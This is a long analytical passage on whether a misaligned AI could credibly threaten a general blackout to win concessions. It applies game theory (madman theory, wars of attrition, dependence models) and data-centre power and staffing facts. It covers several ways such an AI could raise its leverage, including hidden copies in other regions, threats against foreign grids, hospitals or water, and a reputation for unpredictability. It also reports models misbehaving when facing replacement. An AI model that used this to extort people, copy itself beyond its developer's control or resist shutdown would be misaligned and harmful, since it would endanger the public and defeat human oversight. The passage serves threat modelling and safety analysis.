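Political scientists have studied human leaders in a similar position. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (George Downs and David Rocke, 1994) models a leader who knows more than the voters about how a war is going. The worst the voters can do is remove him. If he would lose office after a small defeat, a large one would leave him no worse off, so he may fight on even when voters would want to stop if they knew what he knows. Owners of failing banks have made reckless loans for much the same reason, since others would bear most of the extra losses.

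Hein Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) tests a version of this idea on wars since 1816, with a detailed study of the First World War. It groups leaders by what defeat would do to them. Democratic leaders may lose office but usually keep their freedom, and harsh dictators can often survive a modest defeat through repression. Rulers of regimes in between, such as imperial Germany, could expect exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat. Goemans found that wars last longer when such a regime is losing. As Germany's prospects worsened, its leaders raised their war aims, and in 1917 they gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare, which helped bring the United States into the war.

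Expecting to lose office does not seem to be enough by itself to make leaders start a conflict. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans examined more than 80 years of conflicts and found that leaders who feared a violent removal, such as a coup, were more likely to start one, but leaders who expected to leave by ordinary means, such as an election, were not. This suggests that what an AI expects to happen after it loses control matters more than the loss itself.

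These studies suggest that desperate leaders accept large risks, but they are weak evidence about revenge, because the leaders fought on in the hope that victory would save them. Hitler came closer to revenge on 19 March 1945, when the war was lost and he ordered the destruction of Germany's own transport, communications and industry. The official purpose was to deny them to the enemy, and he made no demand in return for sparing them. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, obstructed the order, and officials left much of it undone. An AI that acted through software might need fewer people to cooperate.

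### Keeping retired models

People could not deter an AI in this position by threatening to punish it, since they already plan to do the worst they can. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, also doubt that deterrence would work on a rogue AI, but because it might have secured its own computers and energy and put itself beyond people's reach. If people can still shut an AI down, they can instead give it something to lose.

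The clearest promise from a developer is in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers every model it has released publicly and, from then on, every model it uses significantly inside the company. Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. One of its reasons was safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thought the commitments went beyond anything he had seen from other developers.

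Anthropic went further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, but according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it and others can request access. The company has not promised the same for every future model, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps running.

How much a misaligned AI values being stored as a file depends on its goals. If it has to be running to achieve them, storage is worth only the chance that somebody will run it again. Suppose the AI values that chance at 1 and a blackout would eliminate it. The AI would then lose 1 by causing the blackout after a refusal, so its threat of revenge would again not be credible.

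Anthropic's promise to keep model weights has no stated exception for models that misbehave. If the company kept the weights whatever the AI did, the AI's payoff would be 1 with or without a blackout, and it would again be indifferent between the two. The promise gives the AI a reason not to cause a blackout mainly if a blackout might destroy the stored copy or ruin the company that keeps it.

Leaving the AI something worth 1 would also do little to discourage it from gambling, since its critical risk would only fall from 1 to 0.9. For that risk to fall to 0.2, the same as people's, the AI would have to keep 8 of the 10 it could get by winning.

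### Paying an AI to cooperate

*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that a small payment is worth nearly as much to them as total victory. In the paper's main example, an AI values *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). It values $100 at 0.63 and $394 at 0.98, and no amount is worth more than 1. Suppose this AI has an even chance of seizing control of the universe and believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. It would cooperate for about $394, while an AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe.

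The same formula gives an AI's critical risk, the highest risk of disaster it would run to win everything. If the AI were certain to receive $394 for giving way, its critical risk would be only about 2%. If it put the chance of payment at 51%, its critical risk would be 50%. For the same $394 to lower its critical risk to 20%, it would have to put that chance at about 82%. If it put the chance below 80%, no payment, however large, would be enough. A later section covers grounds for trusting such promises.

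Training can also make an AI too cautious. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that an extremely risk-averse AI might rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. Such an AI might be drawn to small, low-risk extortion. Caution learned on bets of under $1,000 also might not hold when control of the world is at stake. The paper reports some encouraging early experiments, but nobody can safely run a test with stakes that high.

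Wages are a weak incentive for an AI that people are about to shut down, because it has no future wages to forfeit. Any payment would have to outlast the AI. Redwood Research suggests a donation to a foundation that would represent the AI's interests, with most of the money invested until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. In return, the AI might reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws.

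An AI with nothing left to lose might accept a modest offer because its alternatives are poor. In the worked example, an AI facing shutdown gives its threat a 5% chance of success, for an expected value of 0.5, so it would do better to accept any offer it valued at more than 0.5. In the Transformer article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib describes the danger of offering nothing: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* compares misaligned AIs and people to nations with incompatible goals, and Salib favours letting AIs own property and make contracts.

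There is little evidence yet on whether payment changes what models do. Transformer describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who gave Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks instead of deceiving them. In one version, they promised to give up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they paid. But offering money made no more difference than offering a chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

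### Whether offers reward threats

An offer to one AI can give others a reason to seem dangerous. Transformer gives the example of a developer who pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has schemed. A model might respond by scheming and keeping the evidence to sell. Paying each AI just enough to keep it peaceful would cause a similar problem, because the AIs that had, or claimed to have, the most to gain from rebelling would receive the most.

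An offer made after a threat is a form of compliance, even if it is smaller than the original demand. Developers could avoid this by fixing the payment in advance, making it the same for every model and cancelling it for any model that makes a threat. If the payment was worth 1 to an AI facing shutdown, the AI would then make a threat only if it thought its chance of success was above one in ten. But an AI that had already made a threat would have lost the payment, so it would again have nothing to lose by carrying the threat out. If developers cancelled the payment only after a blackout, the AI would still have a reason to back down, but it would lose nothing by making the threat.

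## Being thought unpredictable

An AI with nothing left to lose can credibly threaten a general blackout. An AI with a lot to lose might also be able to do so if people were unsure whether it minded the loss. In the worked example, people refuse because they know the AI would rather keep 6 than drop to 0. If they did not know its preferences, they would have to guess how likely it was to cause the blackout, and they would do better to comply if they put the chance above 0.2. That figure assumes a single demand, and that people trust the AI not to cause a blackout once they have given in.

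Under what strategists call madman theory, people may believe a threat that would be too costly for a sensible person to carry out if they think the threatener is not sensible. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, contrasts this with the usual way of gaining leverage, which is being stronger. In the game of chicken, the driver of the larger car has an advantage because a crash would do her less damage, but only if both drivers care about damage. A driver who seems not to care can gain an advantage even in a smaller car.

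### From Ellsberg to Nixon

Ellsberg gave the first full account of the theory in a lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness", sixteen days after his lecture on blackmail in March 1959. He argued that a blackmailer who threatens a ruinous war is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad", and he described two ways to seem mad, as McManus (2019) recounts in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. The blackmailer can be unpredictable, so that the victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he can be predictable but want things the victim would not expect. For example, he might be indifferent to the costs of war or regard anything short of total victory as worthless.

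In the worked example, a 1% chance of the blackout would not be enough to make people comply. They would lose 0.2 on average by refusing and 4 by complying. For a 1% chance to persuade them, their loss from the blackout would have to be 400 instead of 20. Ellsberg had nuclear war in mind, where a loss on that scale is easier to imagine.

Schelling made a similar argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he called many of the attributes of rationality "strategic disabilities" in some conflicts. His examples included an anarchist fanatic and mental patients, who can get their way because people believe their threats to kill themselves. He called the tactic the "rationality of irrationality", since it can be sensible to seem, or even to be, unreasonable.

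Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant the lecture as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. But an American president, Richard Nixon, gave the theory its name. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon said he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that "I might do anything to stop the war". Ellsberg did not think Nixon had got the idea from him, and Jervis (2016), in *Thomas C. Schelling*, thought it probably owed more to Nixon's own view of the world than to Schelling's writings.

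Nixon seems to have learned the tactic partly from the Korean War. He had been vice president to Dwight Eisenhower, who believed that he had helped to end that war in 1953 by threatening China with nuclear weapons. The threat may not have had that effect. State Department officials looked into the claim in 1965 and found no record of so specific a threat. Burr and Kimball (2015), who have studied Nixon's Vietnam diplomacy in declassified records, think other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong.

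### The secret alert of October 1969

In 1969 Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger warned North Vietnam to expect "measures of great consequence and force" unless it made concessions by 1 November. The plan behind the warning, code-named Duck Hook, was to mine the country's harbours and bomb its cities. Nixon dropped it in October, with national anti-war protests scheduled for mid-October and mid-November, and instead ordered a worldwide alert of American nuclear forces.

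The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, describe bombers on higher alert, as many missile submarines as possible at sea, and warships manoeuvring from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. Late in the month, the air force ordered bombers carrying nuclear weapons to fly circuits over eastern Alaska. The administration hid the alert from the public and America's allies, and did not tell its own commanders the reason for it. Nixon hoped Soviet leaders would notice and press North Vietnam to settle. On 17 October Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger was using "signal-type activity" around the world to try to "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese.

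Pentagon planners had to find actions that the Soviets would notice but that would not alarm them. They decided against extra reconnaissance flights around the Soviet Union because these might cause an incident. The caution was sensible, but it made the alert a poor display of madness, because a leader who might do anything would not usually take such care to avoid alarming the other side.

The Soviet navy noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended continuing that exercise, but North Vietnam did not give way. Burr and Kimball call the madman diplomacy of 1969 a failure. Nixon then turned to gradually withdrawing American troops while strengthening the South Vietnamese army. An article from Tufts University reports that, by several first-hand and scholarly accounts, Nixon's attempts at madman diplomacy won no concessions.

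The State Department's historians found "no definitive explanation" for the alert in the records, so the Federation of American Scientists, in *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011), considered it unproven that the alert was a signal about Vietnam. Haldeman's diary is good but second-hand evidence that it was. But if historians with access to the secret files still disagree about the alert's purpose, Soviet officials may not have understood it either. The alert is better evidence that such a signal can be too obscure to work than that a president could not have frightened the Soviet Union by seeming mad.

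### What reputations for madness do

McManus argues that earlier writers counted too many things as madness. She distinguishes leaders seen as weighing consequences but having extreme preferences from leaders seen as sometimes acting without weighing them, for instance in anger. She also distinguishes madness that seems confined to certain issues or provocations from madness that seems part of the leader's character. The table gives her prediction for each combination and the leader she used as a case study.

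| | Weighs consequences, but has extreme preferences | Does not always weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **On certain issues or when provoked** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| **In everything** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan) |

In September 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. That month the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that Hitler was "half mad", but after meeting him he told his cabinet he had seen "no signs of insanity". McManus concludes that British officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences, and gave way because they believed, or hoped, that these concerned only uniting Germans in one country. Hitler's occupation of the rest of the Czech lands in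 March 1939 ended that hope, and Britain soon promised to defend Poland. This fits her prediction that people resist a leader who seems extreme about everything, because they expect more demands whatever they do. She chose four cases to see whether the theory was plausible, and does not claim that madness decided any of them.

She also tested the theory on a much larger set of leaders and disputes in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2019), using news reports to measure each leader's reputation for madness and comparing it with the leader's success in coercion. Such a reputation harmed general deterrence, which means discouraging others from starting a dispute. Once a crisis had begun, it was sometimes harmful too, but may have helped under certain conditions. Journalists are more likely to call a leader mad if he gets into many disputes, so some of the link between madness and failed deterrence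 may exist because disputes create the reputation.

In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) reports five survey experiments whose results he considers clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier studies found. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages against foreign opponents, but it also did him significant harm with his own public, which could cancel those advantages. However, survey participants do not face the war they are reading about, and a real leader has to convince people that he is mad, while a researcher can simply describe him that way. Sechser and Fuhrmann, the critics of brinkmanship, found that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to convince people of this with their nuclear threats.

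If an AI seemed erratic, its developer would probably retrain or withdraw it, and its customers and the firms that give it access to their systems would limit what it could do. These reactions could harm the AI more than unhappy voters harm a president, and they would probably come before it could threaten anyone. Seeming unpredictable would therefore first make the AI less safe from interference, much as it weakens general deterrence in McManus's results.

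### Guessing what an AI wants

People threatened by an AI can assume much less about it than they could about a person. A person probably fears death and pain, and his past choices show what he will give up and for what. A model that has learned from human writing can describe fear of being switched off or indifference to it equally well, so its words are weak evidence of either. Its conduct may also be inconclusive, because current models can answer the same question differently when someone rewords or repeats it.

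The sceptic's figure of 0 for the AI after a blackout is therefore a guess. Suppose people think the AI might value a blackout at anything from −10 to 10, with every value equally likely, while it still gets 6 from backing down. It would strike if the value was above 6, which has a chance of 4 in 20, or exactly 0.2. With a range from 0 to 10, the chance would be 0.4 and they should comply. With a range from −30 to 10, it would be 0.1 and they should refuse. The example gives no basis for choosing between these ranges, and Kreps and Wilson had the same difficulty with the traders' initial doubt about the chain store.

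People may learn little from the threat itself. An AI that bluffs still gets 6 when people refuse, so one that would never strike has as much reason to make the threat as one that would. In practice, people might investigate a bluffing AI or shut it down, and that risk would discourage some bluffs. But an inconsistent model might also make a threat for no strategic reason, perhaps because it had learned from stories in which machines make threats.

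Suppose one in a hundred AIs capable of causing a general blackout would do it if its demand were refused, and every such AI would make a threat first. How seriously people should take a threat then depends on how often the other ninety-nine make the same threat.

| Share of the other AIs that make the threat | Chance that a given threat is real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

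If more than about 4% of the harmless AIs made such threats, people would do better to refuse them all. At 10%, about one refusal in eleven would end in a blackout. The average loss per refusal would be 1.8, which is less than the 4 they would lose by complying.

Inconsistent behaviour can thus help or hurt the AI. It widens the range of things people think the AI might do, which raises their estimate of the chance of a strike before they hear any threat. It also makes a threat from the AI weaker evidence. If people already put the chance at 0.25, they should comply even though the threat adds no evidence. If they start at 0.01, as in the table, only a threat that harmless AIs rarely make would raise their estimate enough for them to comply.

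People can get evidence about an AI that Kennedy could not get about Khrushchev. If they have a copy of the model, they can simulate refusing its demands a thousand times and count how often it tries to strike. Fifty attempts would suggest a chance of about 5%, and they could refuse with some confidence. The method works best for an AI whose behaviour really is erratic. An AI with steady goals might recognise the simulation and behave differently, in which case a thousand runs without an attempt would not show how it would respond to a real refusal.

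### Erratic behaviour and strange goals

An AI could pass the 0.2 threshold if people thought it was erratic or if they thought it had strange but steady goals, much as McManus's two kinds of leader could both make credible threats. If people were sure that an AI valued a blackout at 7, they would expect it to strike after every refusal. If they thought it was erratic, they could only estimate the chance that it would strike. McManus expects this uncertainty to lead some opponents to resist when they would have backed down if they had been sure of war. The same should hold for people who put the chance of a blackout at 0.15.

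People would also have less reason to believe that an erratic AI would spare them if they complied. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?*, the economist Sandeep Baliga asks why anyone would change their behaviour for a truly mad leader, who might do something crazy either way. He thinks a successful madman has to be clever, acting crazily when others defy him and accommodating them when they don't.

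An erratic AI might be unable to carry out its threat. Causing a general blackout would presumably take a long series of actions, each of which had to go right. If an AI had a 0.9 probability of keeping to its plan at each of twenty steps, it would finish about 12% of the time. Even if people were certain it would try, the chance of a blackout would be below 0.2. An AI that showed it could carry out such a plan would also show that it was not very erratic. Nixon's planners had a version of this problem.

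Steady but strange goals avoid this difficulty, but not all of them would make the threat more credible. McManus lists three kinds of extreme preference that make a leader unusually willing to fight: he may think war does little harm, care enormously about the issue in dispute, or enjoy taking risks. Caring about the issue helps in a war over territory because fighting can win the territory. A blackout would not lift the AI's restriction, so, as the sceptic argues, how much the AI wanted it lifted would make no difference after a final refusal. A taste for risk would not help then either, since a certain blackout is not a gamble.

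People might still suspect that the AI does not mind the blackout, or that it values carrying out its threats as an end in itself, but its other conduct could count against either suspicion. If it had copied itself to new machines or resisted being switched off, it would have trouble convincing anyone that it did not care about losing the machines it ran on.

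## How much an AI would lose in a blackout

The worked example sets the AI's payoff from a general blackout at 0, but an AI that could keep most of its copies running through one would have much less reason to back down if people refused its demand. People who disagree about whether the threat is credible are therefore partly disagreeing about how much the AI needs people and the systems they run.

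### Replacing the 0

Suppose the AI would keep 4 after causing a general blackout. Its critical risk would rise from 0.4 to about 0.67, because a disaster would take it from 10 to 4 instead of to 0. The table shows how the critical risk changes as the AI keeps more.

| What the AI keeps after a general blackout | What it loses by striking after a refusal | Its critical risk | Chance of compliance it needs before threatening a certain blackout |
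|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | any chance at all |

An AI that would keep 4 would still back down after a refusal, because it gets 6 by doing nothing. The sceptic's objection that the AI would do better by backing down fails only in the last row, where the AI would lose nothing by striking and is therefore indifferent between the two.

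A smaller loss still helps the AI when more than one refusal is at stake. When the AI lost 6 from a strike, a reputation was worth having only if the chance of another encounter was above 60%. With a loss of 2, the chance only has to be above one in three. If the AI hoped that a first blackout would make people give in to avoid a second, the blackout would have to raise the chance of compliance by 0.5, instead of an impossible 1.5. An AI that valued revenge or keeping its word would need that motive to be worth more than 2, instead of more than 6.

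### Mohseni's model of dependence

Mohseni's model addresses a broader question, whether people would still be better off than before AI if they had to bargain with an AI that did not care about them. It is useful here because it separates two reasons such an AI might prefer a deal to a fight.

People and the AI divide one unit of resources, with a share *x* going to people and the rest to the AI. The AI's output is its capability multiplied by its share, but it reaches full productivity only if people receive enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ (theta), which measures its independence from people and ranges from 0, if it can produce nothing without them, to 1, if it produces just as much alone. The cost of conflict to the AI, γ (gamma), is the output it would lose in a fight, as a fraction of what it could produce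 with all the resources at full productivity.

If bargaining fails, the AI gets θ − γ of that maximum. If it agrees to leave people a share *x*, it gets 1 − *x* of it. So it prefers the agreement as long as *x* is below 1 − θ + γ. Capability multiplies both payoffs and cancels out, so a more capable AI does not concede less unless θ or γ also changes.

Proposition 1 follows from this comparison. People can end up better off than before AI only if 1 − θ + γ is larger than the share of resources they need to live as well as they did then. Their leverage is therefore the sum of the AI's dependence on them (1 − θ) and the harm they could do to it (γ). If AI made resources five times as productive in human hands, people would need only a fifth of them, and if that were also enough to keep human labour going, 1 − θ + γ would have to exceed one fifth.

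- At θ = 0.7, dependence alone gives people leverage of 0.3, and an agreement that leaves them better off is possible.
- At θ = 0.9, dependence gives them only 0.1, so they would also have to be able to inflict a cost of more than 0.1.
- At θ = 1, all their leverage would have to come from a cost of more than 0.2.

The proposition gives the conditions under which a good agreement is possible, but it does not show that people would get one. An AI with enough bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working, which might be less than they had before. Mohseni also shows that a relationship that depends on γ alone does not benefit both sides, since the AI would do better if there were no people.

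He assumes, but does not derive, that AI systems become more independent as they become more capable, and that the harm people can do shrinks relative to what the AI can produce. Either assumption could be wrong. He notes that new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, in which case the AI's dependence on people may not end.

In the model, 1 − θ + γ is also the share of its maximum output that the AI would lose if relations broke down, so the same two things that give people leverage also make a ruinous threat hard to believe. But θ describes an AI that has all the resources and no human help, whereas a blackout takes away some of the resources for a limited time, after which the help may return. An AI with θ close to 0 might come through a one-day blackout almost unharmed but not survive a one-year blackout. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that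 AI systems need still requires people. No one appears to publish such a measure yet, so the best evidence comes from the data centre industry.

### How long the electricity would last

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% that year. The agency expects the total for all data centres to reach about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Most operators prefer to take their power from the grid.

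When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for the few minutes it takes to start the generators. Diesel engines drove over 74% of the back-up generators that data centres installed in 2024, according to the textbook chapter *Diesel Generators*. Most sites store enough diesel for about 48 hours, according to Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel*. Enchanted Rock sells gas generators, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise diesel's weaknesses, but other estimates are roughly similar. An analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace*, found no consensus on how many hours a site needs and said some businesses in Texas were considering 50 to 100.

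A typical site would therefore need fuel deliveries after two to four days. Enchanted Rock calculates that a 500-megawatt site burns about 870,000 gallons of diesel a day and would need 219 tanker loads to refill a two-day store. These deliveries also depend on the grid. According to Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Supplier Trap*, many fuel terminals and depots in Texas had no power for days after Winter Storm Uri in 2021 and Hurricane Beryl in 2024, and could not pump the fuel they held.

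An AI could make the stored fuel last longer by running fewer copies of itself. If a site switched off nine-tenths of its machines and its fuel use fell in proportion, a two-day store would last about 20 days. The AI would do a tenth of its usual work during that time, so whether this counts as a large loss depends on its goals. Someone would also have to let it decide which machines stayed on.

Data centers' back-up equipment has rarely had to run through a long outage. Most operators interviewed for *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's legislative auditors, JLARC, said they had at most two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting only a few hours. Their generators ran mostly for maintenance tests.

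Back-up power systems can also fail. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that power was the main cause of 56% of operators' most recent damaging outages. Their employer, the Uptime Institute, does not count the grid as a cause, so these were faults in the sites' own equipment. In another of the institute's surveys, generator failures contributed to 28% of power-related outages, and failures of the switches that transfer a site between power supplies contributed to 34%. These figures cover only outages that occurred, so they do not show how often back-up power works as planned. Fewer than half of operators had any damaging outage in the previous three years.

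### Staff and spare parts

A large data centre needs few workers once it is built. Industry representatives told Virginia's auditors that a typical 250,000-square-foot site has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. But operators can't easily replace them. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 53% of respondents had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. Large AI sites also need more staff and newer skills than ordinary ones.

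Technicians still do the physical work in data centres. According to IEEE Spectrum, the best-established use of AI in running these facilities is predicting when a machine will need servicing, and other systems tune the cooling plant. Such systems make technicians more efficient, but they still have to replace the parts themselves.

AI work also wears out the equipment. According to the IEA, a site's load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. Fortune (2026) reports that such swings are making batteries, generators and cooling systems fail or wear out far sooner than expected. Some replacements are already scarce. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, and orders for gas turbines jumped by 70% in 2025.

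There seems to be no tested estimate of how long an AI could run unattended. A reasonable guess for a typical site in a general blackout is two to four days, which is how long its backup fuel would last. A site that still had power would be limited by the lack of repairs, and how long it would last is much harder to guess. If 1% of servers failed each month and nobody replaced them, 89% would still be working after a year. But one broken pump or network switch can stop a whole hall of servers, and that could happen in the first week.

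The AI's loss depends heavily on how long the blackout lasts. If engineers restored power within a day, many sites would have run on diesel throughout, and most of the AI's loss would come from what people did to it afterwards. People could cut off its access, erase its copies or decline to start them again. The loss from this punishment is Mohseni's γ, which does not depend on fuel. If the blackout lasted for months, the AI would lose a great deal even if nobody tried to punish it.

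### Copies in many places

An AI could lose less by running in several places at once. Suppose its copies were spread equally across three regions with separate grids, and its payoff was proportional to the number running. A blackout in one region would reduce its payoff from 6 to 4, the figure used above. An AI that needed only one running copy to pursue its goals would lose almost nothing, while one that needed all the computing power it could get would bear the full loss of each region.

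The developer of a commercial model normally decides where copies run, and many developers already use data centres in several countries for ordinary reasons. The developer would not choose the location of copies that an AI made without permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers simplified versions of the tasks an AI would need to complete to make such copies. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on less than 5% of them, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded on more than 60%.

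The institute thinks it unlikely that the models it tested could copy themselves under real conditions. They would have to complete several steps without anyone noticing, and they did worst at the later ones, getting a copy running and keeping it running. An AI with a 0.6 chance at each of four steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. It could try again, but every failure might give it away. The institute had found no evidence by then of a model trying to copy itself unprompted. Its tests covered models released up to October 2025, so they show the direction of change better than they show what the newest systems can do.

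Few places could run a copy of a large AI model, because such models need dense clusters of chips, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains. Northern Virginia has 13% of the world's data centre capacity and a quarter of the Americas'. Many of an AI's copies might therefore end up on the same grid.

Copying the AI widely also weakens the threat people can make in return. A government threatened with a blackout can order data centres on its own territory to shut the AI down, but it can only ask other governments to do the same. Suppose a blackout in one region left the AI with 4, and there was an even chance that the other regions would then shut down the remaining copies. The AI would keep 2 on average, and its critical risk would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. An agreement among governments to act together after a strike would therefore make the AI's threat less credible, if the AI expected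 them to honour it.

However, copies would also protect the AI in peacetime, which would make its threat less credible. An AI whose copies nobody could easily remove might value its position without the demand at 8 instead of 6. If copying also let it keep 4 after a blackout, its critical risk would be 2/6, or about 0.33, down from 0.4, because it would lose 4 by striking and gain only 2 if people gave in. An AI that had got copies out of its developer's control would also have escaped some of its restrictions already, so it would have less use for permission.

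### Supplies of its own

Some developers are building data centres that would need the grid less or not at all, usually because a grid connection can take years. The IEA estimates that gas generators on site could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Data centres are expected to use 950 terawatt-hours that year, an average of about 108 gigawatts, so these generators would cover at most a quarter of demand. The real share would probably be lower, because a reliable site has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs.

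Another design needs much less fuel. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) describes off-grid sites that would get about 90% of their energy from solar panels and 10% from gas, with batteries to cover the gaps. If a blackout cut off the gas, such a site could keep running at reduced power until its equipment failed. Few such sites exist, and Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors still know little about how reliable they are. It suggests that more failures could leave the industry more dependent on the grid than many AI companies hope.

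On-site power supplies belong to the companies that build them. A solar farm might keep an AI running during a blackout, but the people who run the site could still turn the AI off, and they would have a strong reason to if it had caused the blackout. On-site power therefore reduces only the physical part of the AI's loss, unless the AI also controls the site. To control it, the AI would need people willing to work for it or machines that could do their jobs.

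### Systems the AI does not need

An AI might also threaten something it could do without. Data centres are highly concentrated in a few large economies (IEA, 2025), so a blackout in most countries would stop very little AI. An AI that ran mainly in the United States could threaten the grid of a small country elsewhere, and carrying out the threat would do it almost no direct harm.

The people who would suffer in a foreign blackout are not the people who could lift the restriction. If those who could lift it counted the blackout as a loss of 5 instead of 20, they should comply only if they thought the chance of a strike was above 0.8. Threatening a foreign grid therefore makes the AI more credible but gives it less leverage, as threatening a small outage does. The problem is less severe within one country. The United States has three largely separate grids, and a federal government that could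 lift the restriction would care a good deal about a blackout on any of them.

Mohseni also shows that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several interchangeable groups of people, each group has no more leverage than if the AI did not need it at all. An AI that depends completely on electricity may therefore hardly depend on any one country's supply. People in a threatened country could then confidently refuse the AI's demands only if the countries hosting it were prepared to act on their behalf.

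The AI could instead target services meant for people, such as hospitals, tap water or public transport. It would still lose something, because the technicians who maintain its chips need hospitals, shops, roads and wages paid on time, and many cooling systems use water from the same utilities that supply homes. The loss would come later and be smaller than in a blackout, but it would grow the longer the services stayed down.

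Failures can also spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which several services can fail together. They may share a weakness, such as the same faulty software, or one may rely on another that fails, as the Texas fuel depots relied on the grid. Either could bring the damage back to the AI. Disturbances can travel a long way on a shared grid. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when a single data centre disconnected. A flicker is much less serious than a blackout, so the incident is better evidence of how far a disturbance can reach than of how much distant harm it can do.

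Suppose an AI threatened a system that it did not need, but there was a one in ten chance that the failure would spread and leave it with nothing. It would then lose 0.6 on average by striking, so the strict objection still holds. But the AI would run a risk of up to 0.87 to win, and a strike would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of compliance with the next demand by more than 0.15. Engineers who made failures less likely to spread would spare people a great deal of harm, but they would also reduce the AI's expected loss from this kind of strike.

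## Which side could bear the damage longer

The worked example treats a blackout as a single event that leaves the AI with 0 and people with −20, but a longer blackout would do more harm to both. If the AI could undo repairs as fast as engineers made them, the power would stay off until one side gave in. If each day lowered the AI's payoff by 0.5 and people's by 1, the AI's payoff would reach 0 after 12 days and people's would reach −20 after 20.

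This is a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer harm until one gives up and loses. The biologist Maynard Smith devised the model in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) to explain how animals can settle a dispute by display, without fighting.

### How long each side waits

In the model, two animals compete for something worth *V* to each of them, and the one willing to display longer gets it. Both suffer more harm the longer the loser takes to leave. No fixed display time would be stable. If every animal were prepared to display for the same time, one prepared to display slightly longer would always win. But if displaying that long did each animal harm worth more than half of *V*, each would lose on average, and an animal that left at once would do better.

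Maynard Smith found a stable pattern in which waiting times vary at random. The chance that an animal's limit is close to a loss *x* is proportional to e^(−*x*/*V*), where *V* is the value of the prize, so many animals leave early and a few stay much longer. An animal that is still there is as likely to leave in the next minute as it was in the first.

The same reasoning works when one side loses more per day than the other. Each side would gain 4 by winning (the AI would get 10 instead of 6, and people 0 instead of −4). In a mixed equilibrium, each side picks its moment to quit at random, so it must be equally willing to stay or quit. Otherwise it would do one of the two for certain. The AI loses 0.5 a day by staying, so it is equally willing if people quit at a rate of 0.125 a day, because 4 × 0.125 = 0.5. People lose 1 a day by staying, so the AI has to quit at a rate of 0.25 a day. Each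 side therefore quits at a rate equal to the other side's daily loss divided by the other side's gain from winning.

Oddly, the AI would give way first in two contests out of three, even though it loses half as much per day as people do and the prize is the same size for both. This is because it quits at twice the rate. The table shows how the result changes as the AI's daily loss varies and people's stays at 1.

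| The AI's daily cost | Rate at which the AI quits, per day | Rate at which people quit, per day | Chance that the AI gives way first | Average length in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 67% | 2.7 |
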